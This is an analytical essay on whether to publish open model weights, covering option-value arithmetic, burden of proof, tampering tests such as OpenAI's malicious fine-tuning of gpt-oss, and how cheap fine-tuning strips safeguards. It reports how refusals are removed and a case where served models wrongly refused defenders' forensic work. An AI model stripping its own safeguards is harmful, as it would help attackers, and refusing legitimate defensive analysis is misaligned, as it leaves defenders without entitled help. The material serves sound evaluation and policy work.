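Uncertainty can make both waiting and serving more attractive. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) shows that, for companies deciding whether to adopt AI, greater uncertainty with the same average outcome can raise the value of deferring and of a pilot project whose losses are limited. It leaves the value of an immediate, irreversible commitment unchanged. Serving a model resembles such a pilot. If the developer's model had a 50% chance of causing harm of 15 a period, the average harm would still be 7.5 and publishing would still be worth 5, but waiting would be worth only 5 and serving only 7.5. A rare, severe danger gives a developer much more reason to keep its options open than a common, mild one with the same average harm.

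The example may overstate the case for serving, because it assumes that a served model is as useful as a published one. OpenAI lists benefits that only published weights bring, such as research on a model's inner workings and use on people's own devices. But a developer could serve the model in the first period and publish it in the second if it is safe, which would delay those benefits by only one period. Publishing immediately would beat this plan only if a published model brought a benefit of more than about 16.7 a period, two-thirds more than a served one.

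Publication may also be partly reversible. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a government ban could reach the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, and drive a dangerous model underground. If such a ban ended a share r of all use of a dangerous model in the second period, publishing now would be worth 5 + 7r. The ban would have to end about 64% of use for publishing to be as good as waiting. Even this calculation overstates the benefit of a ban, because it assumes that a ban stops harmful and harmless uses equally. A legitimate company would probably obey the law, but the people who kept copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its withdrawal included those most determined to misuse it.

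### When waiting teaches nothing

All of this assumes that everyone learns the truth after one period. Suppose instead that the danger becomes visible only after outsiders have improved the published model, for instance with a new fine-tuning method or better scaffolding. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers for a period then learns nothing about the danger in that time. If it publishes anyway, it gets 2.5 from the second period, which is 2.5 less than it would have got by publishing immediately.

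If only an irreversible commitment can bring new information, the usual argument for waiting may no longer hold. Charlier examined this type of problem in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The OECD similarly argues that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

This removes only one argument for caution. A developer that expects to learn nothing should compare publishing with never publishing, so the threshold returns to 6.7%. At a probability of 8%, publishing would be worth −4, and the developer should keep the weights private because the expected harm is too high, even though it will not know more later. Serving may also remain attractive. If the danger comes entirely from changes that only people with the weights can make, and nobody steals the weights, a served model avoids that danger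 and is worth 20 over the two periods.

In most real cases, the developer learns something by waiting, but not everything. Suppose tests during the waiting period would catch a dangerous model with probability q and never flag a safe one. Waiting is then worth 2.5 + 7q, which exceeds the 5 from publishing now if q is above about 36%. A one-period delay can therefore be justified even if the tests would miss up to nearly two-thirds of dangerous models.

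Shorter tests can be much weaker and still justify the delay. If testing takes a tenth of a period, the model remains in use for the other 1.9 periods, and the tests need to catch only about 2% of dangerous models. This strongly supports having some gate before publication, since a few weeks of testing are short compared with years of use, but it gives little support to a long moratorium in which nobody runs informative tests. The gate's value is the value of what the developer can learn before release, minus the benefits lost during the delay.

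*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper on investment decisions, finds that the argument for holding back remains valid in many settings if information is worth more to people with more flexibility. Publishing weights is an extreme case because the developer can no longer act on what it learns. In the example, learning the truth after one period is worth 7 to a developer that serves its model and nothing to one that has published it.

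A developer that would otherwise learn nothing by delaying release can try to find a way to learn while it waits. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, through which customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's computers. The company argues that such a service lets it watch how people change a model before it decides whether to publish the weights. It has a commercial interest in selling the service, but its reasoning is sound for modifications that customers can make through it. The company cannot learn this way what people might do with methods that nobody has invented yet.

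Developers that are behind their competitors can also learn about misuse without delaying their own releases. If a served model with similar abilities has been in public use for several months, its provider may already have seen how people misuse it. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a gap of a year or two between the best models and open ones so that the world can evaluate and prepare for large risks. If open models caught up, the post would require a period in which defenders could use a new model before its weights became public. But the gap in cyber capability is only a few months, and the misuse a provider sees on its own service may not predict what people will do with weights they can alter.

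### Lasting losses from withholding

The example treats waiting as a choice that the developer can always reverse, but a developer who releases the weights a year later can't recover the lost year. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. The OECD uses climate policy to show that acting and waiting can both involve irreversible losses, since money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, and warming may do irreversible damage while governments wait.

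For open weights, one such loss may be weaker defences. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a world in which a developer keeps a powerful model private and other people look for substitutes, for example by stealing weights, building their own model or using a foreign one. In the basic version, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. The probability that a group has found one by time t is

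1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the group's rate of finding substitutes, 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of withholding, about 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing at the start would have given the model to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so it would have helped defenders more if both groups found the model equally useful.

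Commey chose these rates for illustration, and different ones reverse the result. If defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do, publication helps attackers more. It also helps opportunists, such as petty criminals who would never have stolen or built a model but can download one. They gain almost the full benefit of publication because they had no other way to get the model.

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a small real example of how relying on served models can hinder defenders. Commey recounts that the company's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial served models refused, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the evidence as an attack. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran themselves. The case supports having capable open-weight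 models available, but it doesn't show that a developer should publish the most powerful ones, since an existing public model was enough.

Concentrated power is another possible loss. If only a few companies control the best models, everyone else may come to depend on them, and competitors may struggle to catch up even if the companies publish their weights later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes this worry seriously and argues that an AI can truly be its user's property only if its weights are open. The essay is neutral on open weights overall, however, and doubts that they can last.

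In the example, waiting is worth 4.5 more than publishing now, so immediate publication would be the better choice if one period's delay caused a lasting loss of more than 4.5. For publication to be better than serving, the loss would have to exceed 7. Nobody has good estimates for either side of the comparison. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions and compared four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with few restrictions. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of combinations and publication with safeguards in 43.6%. When Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, the figures were almost equal at 32.3% and 33.4%. The best policy therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, though these shares don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

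Commey also varied the cost of lasting failures under controlled access, such as a provider being compromised or captured by political interests. Controlled access was best in 25.8% of combinations when this cost was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% when it was in the highest. An analysis that counts only publication as irreversible will therefore tend to favour withholding.

### Who has to prove what

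Because estimates of harm and benefit are so uncertain, much of the practical dispute is about what should happen when neither side can prove its case. In his essay *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web software project Drupal, argues for allowing publication by default. He accepts that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting open weights, but he wants a government to have clear evidence before it blocks a release. The evidence must show that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger instead of moving it to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met this standard, though he expected one to do so eventually.

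If a standard of "clear evidence" means that danger must be more likely than not, the threshold for publishing is 50%. In the two-period example, the threshold is b/(2h − b), which equals 50% only when h = 1.5b. The standard is therefore right only if a dangerous model would do harm worth one and a half times its benefit. Buytaert reserves his test for disasters with mass casualties, where the harm would be many times the benefit, so a much smaller probability of danger should be enough to justify waiting.

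He also favours a high bar because rules that only the largest companies can satisfy may protect them from competition without making anyone safer, and may leave other organisations dependent on a few providers whose systems they cannot inspect. On the option-value account, he is also right to ask whether a block would work, because h should not include harm that will happen anyway. That requires a careful estimate of the added harm, but not near-certainty about it.

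An Astral Codex Ten essay gives a political argument for waiting for evidence. It says that governments rarely act before a disaster and react strongly after one, so campaigners should press for early action only where the first small disaster would come too late for governments to prevent a large one. The essay predicts that criminal hacking with open models will cause billions of dollars in damage and then provoke a ban. It also predicts that AI will make bioterrorism slightly more effective before making it vastly more so, which would give governments a warning. But it concedes that bioterrorist attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a large attack may become possible before any small one occurs.

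This argument treats publication itself as a way of learning. It works best across a series of models, where governments can learn from the misuse of a weak model to restrict a stronger one. It works badly for any single model, because a ban after the first attack would leave the weights that made it possible in circulation, and those weights might become more dangerous as people found better ways to use them.

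People who put the burden on developers reply that a mistaken decision to withhold a model can be corrected, while a mistaken release cannot. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and that its developer can then publish it. The company therefore proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. This argument is persuasive about the weights but less so about the benefits lost while they are withheld, which may include some of the defences that were supposed to make later publication safe.

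The two sides disagree less about testing than about what should follow from it. Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing their models before release. MacCarthy wants the US government's safety reviews, which reportedly exclude open-weight models, to cover them as well, and would ban models that fail. He argues that publishing weights is a business choice that shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more capable models, so the burden of proof would rise with the possible harm. The break-even formula supports this approach because the acceptable probability of danger falls as h grows, so a developer needs better evidence of safety before publishing. Tests before publication would have to establish how dangerous the model might become in other people's hands, because the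 formula cannot.

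## Testing the most dangerous version that others could make

A developer that cannot withdraw its model has to find out before release what other people could turn it into. Testing only the version it will upload isn't enough, because people can make many other versions from the weights, and the uploaded one is usually among the least dangerous. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result.

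### Why testing the shipped model gives only a lower bound

Let C(v) be the score that version v of a model gets on a test of some dangerous ability, and let V be the set of versions that attackers could make. The developer needs to know the highest score in that set:

W = max C(v), over all v in V

The shipped model, v₀, belongs to V, since an attacker can always use it unmodified. C(v₀) therefore cannot be higher than W, but it can be much lower. The difference, W − C(v₀), is the elicitation gap of a test on the shipped model. Because of this gap, a high score shows that the release is dangerous, but a low score is little evidence that it is safe.

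Refusals alone can make this gap large. One of OpenAI's tests, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained further scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing the released model therefore understated what a modified version could do by more than 20 points, even though OpenAI ran the test correctly.

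Strong refusals can prevent a tester from getting a score. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Those refusals are part of what protects the public when a model is served, but for an open-weight model they mostly interfere with the measurement.

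MacCarthy considers the objection that testing open-weight models is pointless because criminals will use altered versions. He replies that people can also remove the safety features of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This shows that closed models share the weakness, but it doesn't answer the objection to testing the shipped version. A better reply is that developers can alter the model themselves and test the altered version.

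In *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that any set of prompts, however large, gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because somebody else may find a prompt that elicits worse behaviour. They propose that evaluators also change the model's weights or internal activity, which they call tampering.

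### How much danger refusals conceal

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that measures a model before and after someone removes its safeguards. The paper applies it to ten models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families.

Ideally, they would have asked each model for help with real attacks and had experts check the answers, but they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one would be dangerous. They measured two things separately instead. One was knowledge, which they tested with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover subjects relevant to weapons and hacking. The other was compliance, the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answered instead of refusing. They then multiplied the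 two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

They removed safeguards by fine-tuning the models on a few dozen harmful examples and, separately, by suppressing refusals without training. They also fine-tuned models on harmless examples, because earlier research had found that ordinary users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

In the biology tests of the Llama models, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them greatly increased compliance with harmful requests. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of these requests, while altered models answered up to 95%. With accuracy fixed at 85%, an increase in compliance from 5% to 95% would raise a model's score (accuracy multiplied by compliance) from about 0.04 to 0.81.

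The original models' scores stayed roughly constant as size increased, because larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. When the safeguards were removed, scores rose with size. A developer that tested only the shipped versions might conclude that its largest model was no more dangerous than its smallest.

The method of removal also matters. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of a model's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while the training-free method left it about the same. A developer that tried only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how useful an altered model would be.

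The scores are rough because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on harmful ones, and multiplying the two figures would then overstate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two model families, whose safeguards were not designed to resist tampering. Their software can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight processors, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about nine times that size.

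The results still support a minimum standard of testing the model with its refusals removed, which takes little work. A developer that tests only a version that refuses learns little about what others could do with its weights. Removing the refusals reveals the model's existing capabilities, but an attacker could also train it to gain new ones.

### What tampering tests can predict

Nobody can try every possible alteration, so a tampering test is more useful if its results also apply to attacks that the tester didn't try. Che and colleagues examined this with models whose makers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge or strengthen refusals, attacking them with both prompts and tampering. A model's resistance to the attacks depended largely on a few underlying factors. The success of some tampering attacks also correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held back.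 Tampering is therefore useful for testing served models too, since it can reveal a weakness to prompts that nobody has found yet.

A correlation is less reassuring when one successful attack is enough to defeat a safeguard. Casper and colleagues note that safeguards that look robust against some kinds of tampering can fail against others, and that small changes to the training settings can determine whether they fail. Most research has tested fine-tuning, but people can also weaken a model's safety by merging it with another model, compressing it or removing parts of it. If testers agreed on a narrow set of attacks, developers could design superficial safeguards that withstand only those attacks.

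Shared software makes the results easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures both how harmful and how capable the altered model is. Both are needed because an attack that removes every refusal but ruins the model's reasoning does not produce a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in mid-July 2025. On 12 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and said he didn't know how long it would take. Aidan Clark, a head of research at the company, posted that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire the model later. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported both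 statements. The company released the model in early August, about three weeks late.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the test that OpenAI ran before the release. In this test, which they call malicious fine-tuning, they went beyond removing refusals and tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because they thought the model was far from the danger level there and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

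OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes.

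The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

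### How the altered model scored

OpenAI compared the result with its own served model, o3, to assess whether gpt-oss could reach the framework's "High" level, since OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI also compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to assess the marginal risk of the release.

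| Test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
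| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Biology knowledge and problem-solving | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Hacking skill | Worse | No comparison |
| Five simulated computer networks | Attacks that need several steps | Both scored 0% without hints | No comparison |

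In biology, the extra training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Letting it answer each question many times and choosing the most common answer didn't help.

OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in the model's original training data by about half. The cut seems to have had no effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a served model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little from putting the material back, but they did not test this and list that as a limitation of the study.

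In cybersecurity, malicious fine-tuning barely improved the model. It had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a good approach too early. The researchers also tried other kinds of training and let the model choose among several possible next steps, but nothing added more than four percentage points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for weaknesses, but an intruder who failed hundreds of times on a live system would probably be noticed.

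The small improvement could mean that the weights held little more hacking ability, or that OpenAI had not found the right way to draw it out. The failures suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right, because better scaffolding might help the model manage its time and use tools. The researchers acknowledge that they used simple scaffolding and that other studies have obtained better results with more elaborate scaffolding.

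### From the scores to publication

OpenAI made two arguments for publishing gpt-oss. First, the altered model was generally no better than o3, which was below the High level, so a well-funded attacker would probably not get gpt-oss to that level either. Second, other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so publishing it would add little. Wallace and colleagues write that these results, along with other evidence, contributed to the decision to release the model.

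The comparison with o3 is weaker than it sounds in the paper's summary. According to the summary, the altered model underperforms o3. This is true of most of OpenAI's own tests, but the two models were about level on SecureBio's tests. o3 was also not far below the High level in biology, and OpenAI had already decided in July 2025 to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area. A model that roughly matches o3 may be below High, but with little margin for error.

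The comparison with open-weight models is more cautious. OpenAI compared the worst version of gpt-oss it could make with ordinary versions of the Chinese models, which it hadn't fine-tuned maliciously or given the same tools. This probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But the researchers point out that if releases are judged only by marginal risk, a series of open-weight models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step. They therefore recommend considering the absolute level of danger as well.

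### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the test before it was final. One of them, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an account of its review in October 2025. METR assessed whether OpenAI's methods could show that a malicious actor might push gpt-oss-120b to the High level, but not whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

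The reviewers initially saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts came from o4-mini, the model OpenAI had first tried the method on, so METR was advising on the plan before seeing how gpt-oss responded to the method. METR later read the published paper to check what OpenAI had changed.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the experts in the other three biology tests that OpenAI used, so this test could strongly affect whether a model counted as High. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, described its imagined attacker more clearly, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused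 by lack of ability.

OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight. OpenAI adopted most of the advice on drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six recommendations for additional tests.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to explain what would make a model count as High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't reveal them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered model scored below o3 on a given test, but not what score would have stopped the release or how large a safety margin OpenAI left.

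The review was not fully independent either. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI asked it to remove one passage comparing the published paper with the confidential draft. That passage was part of METR's discussion of the missing thresholds.

METR also notes that the choice of attacker limits the test. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, and a criminal could then start from those weights. Neither OpenAI's test nor METR's review covered this case, because the start-up would have more resources than the imagined attacker.

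### Choosing which attacker to imitate

The result of such a test depends on whom the testers imitate. A government laboratory and an amateur with a rented computer could make very different things from the same weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* therefore proposes that developers write down the attacker's characteristics before they test, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance.

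The proposal describes an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. These can vary independently, so a small extremist group might have little money or equipment but good knowledge of biology and plenty of time.

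On this scale, OpenAI's imagined attacker has the second-highest level of funding, between $1 million and $10 million, and enough technical skill to retrain a model. OpenAI's paper doesn't give a time limit or the size of the group, though both affect how many attempts the test should allow. A test that allows a hundred attempts will overstate the risk from an attacker who can make only five, and may understate it for one who has six months and can make far more than a hundred.

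Most companies describe the attacker less precisely. The proposal surveys the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. One of the clearest, from the American company Magic, describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and four don't describe an attacker at all in the areas surveyed. Two developers may therefore both report that their models are safe when one has assumed a much weaker attacker than the other. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax are largely missing from the survey because they haven't published comparable descriptions.

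A profile also helps testers choose what to measure. In a March 2026 study that the proposal cites, novices who could use several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet search. That result is important if the feared attacker is a novice, but it doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained virologist.

The proposal comes from a master's project, and its levels draw on research into terrorism and cybersecurity instead of experiments with AI. The proposal would make a developer's assumptions visible, but the developer could still choose an attacker that its model was likely to withstand. Outside reviewers would have to question the choice of attacker as well as the scores.

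### How many developers run these tests

Few developers report anything comparable. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices for open-weight models in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one met all of the practices numbered PE1 to PE4, while most met none. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

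Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. Meta, for example, reported that it had assessed the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for its Llama models, but Dombrowski and colleagues found neither its methods nor its results. They also knew of no sign that Meta or Alibaba had removed their models' safeguards before testing.

Cost explains part of this, since not every developer can spend a million dollars attacking its own model. But removing the refusals from a small or medium-sized model takes only one machine and modest work, and it corrects the largest known error in tests of shipped models. Teaching a model new dangerous skills is the expensive part, and it matters most for models that come close to a danger level once their refusals are gone.

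### What a malicious fine-tuning test can rule out

The worst case W depends on the methods and money available to attackers, and on the area of harm. Let W(T, B) be the highest score that anyone could reach in one area with methods T and budget B, and let m be the most capable version that the developer found, which may be the original. If methods later improve to T′, which includes the old ones, and budgets grow to B′, then

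C(v₀) ≤ C(m) ≤ W(T, B) ≤ W(T′, B′)

Malicious fine-tuning moves the developer's estimate from C(v₀) to C(m). C(m) is still a lower bound on the worst case, because the developer may have missed something. It is a good estimate only if the developer searched at least as well as a real attacker with the same resources would. OpenAI had good reason to think it did, because few attackers have training methods or staff to match its own. But it used fairly small sets of specialised data and simple scaffolding. Its hacking exercises covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws.

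The gpt-oss result therefore supports only the conclusion that an attacker with mid-2025 methods and a budget in the low millions of dollars would probably not have made gpt-oss much better than o3 at the biology and hacking tasks that OpenAI tested. Most of those tasks were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack, so even for such an attacker, the scores are limited evidence of whether an attack would succeed.

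Within these limits, the test answers the objection about untested derivatives if OpenAI's altered version was at least as dangerous as anything others would make. Beyond them, the objection still applies. A state programme or a large company can spend more than OpenAI's imagined attacker, and the same million dollars will buy more computing as hardware gets cheaper. Harms outside biology and hacking need their own tests. For self-improvement, OpenAI relied on ordinary benchmarks of both the released model and a version without refusals.

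A developer can narrow some of these gaps by paying for a larger test or covering more areas. To account for later methods, it has to guess how far W(T′, B′) will rise above W(T, B). Evidence of how much people have improved published models in the past would make that guess better, but a single test before release cannot provide that evidence.

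## How fine-tuning after release changes a model

Fine-tuning can remove a published model's safeguards or add abilities the model lacked. Removing safeguards exposes abilities the model already has, so a developer can see most of the result before release by removing them itself. Adding abilities requires data, training methods or stronger models to learn from, and some of these may not exist until long after the release.

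### Removal and addition

Let r be the shipped model v₀ with its safeguards removed and nothing else changed. As before, C is a version's score on a dangerous task and W is the highest score anyone could reach. The elicitation gap of a test on the shipped model then has two parts:

W − C(v₀) = [C(r) − C(v₀)] + [W − C(r)]

The gap between a released model's test score and that of the best version anyone later trains consists of the ability that the safeguards conceal and the ability that further training adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the released model scores 5%, the same model without safeguards scores 60%, and the best version anyone trains in the next two years scores 75%. The gap is 70 points. The safeguards concealed 55 of them, which the developer could have measured before release, and further training added the other 15.

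The boundary between latent and new abilities is blurred in practice, because further training can teach a model new facts or improve its use of what it already knows. Casper and colleagues call unmeasured room for improvement a "capability overhang" and say researchers understand it poorly for open-weight models. For a developer deciding on a release, it matters less whether an ability was latent than whether anyone could have drawn it out with the means available at the time.

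### How little training removes safeguards

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* For less than $0.20, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a served model, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less severely.

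Newer models are no harder to alter than older ones. *TamperBench*, a toolkit for comparing tampering attacks, covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Its harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether a model complies with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

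Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five whose makers had added special defences. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a preliminary test with 64 harmful examples, in which Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93.

These results are more worrying because the limit on lost knowledge meant that the reported attacks left the models largely intact. Without that limit, the general knowledge score of the most harmful-looking version of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to anything but be little use to a criminal.

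Harmless fine-tuning also raised the harmfulness scores, so a company that trains a model on its own documents may weaken its refusals without noticing.

### How many models without safeguards circulate

According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), users uploaded 3,471 original models without safeguards to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which run on ordinary computers.

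Production rose sharply in late 2025, when a new tool automated the work. People published about 89 such models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had posted, but 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models remain elsewhere.

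The count is a poor measure of how dangerous these models are. About 41% of the entries have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that used models without safeguards, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37%, was general chatbots. The true number of models could be higher or lower, because an AI model sorted the Hugging Face entries in a single pass, nobody checked its work against human judgements, and the survey left out private copies and other hosting sites.

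An earlier count was much larger. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the use of such models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The two studies used different search methods and definitions, so their totals aren't directly comparable. The models in the earlier study averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, so downloads were concentrated in a small number of popular models. Hugging Face had flagged about 17% of them as breaking its content policy.

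Models altered to remove their safeguards don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models answered 74.1% of unsafe requests. A developer that thoroughly removes refusals for pre-release testing may therefore test a more compliant model than many in circulation.

Transformer reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI had already reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero in its own tests, so versions that merely stop refusing are close to something it examined. Their number therefore doesn't show that the test failed, but it does mean the developer should assume that even an unskilled user will have a version that doesn't refuse.

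### How DeepSeek improved other companies' models

Alibaba published the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, and Meta published several Llama 3 models that year. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek then used R1 to improve six of the older Qwen and Llama models, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek used distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. It assembled about 800,000 training examples with R1's help, most of them worked solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It then fine-tuned the older models on these examples, without using reinforcement learning.

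Soon afterwards, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) that far less training could produce much of the gain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 specialised processors.

The table compares the original model with the two improved ones. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

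| Model | Added training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | About 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had not trained to follow instructions, so the first row is only an approximate starting point for DeepSeek's model. AIME 2024 also has just 30 problems, but an increase from about a quarter of them to nearly three-quarters is too large to dismiss as noise.

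The Llama models improved too. Meta had reported a GPQA Diamond score of 50.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek reported 65.2% for the distilled version. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 after distillation, while GPT-4o scored 9.3% in DeepSeek's comparison.

It is debatable how much of this ability was new. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason from the vast text in its original training, and that their 1,000 examples mainly activated the skill. This is plausible, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach much mathematics. Part of the gain also comes from the improved models writing longer reasoning before they answer, which uses more inference compute.

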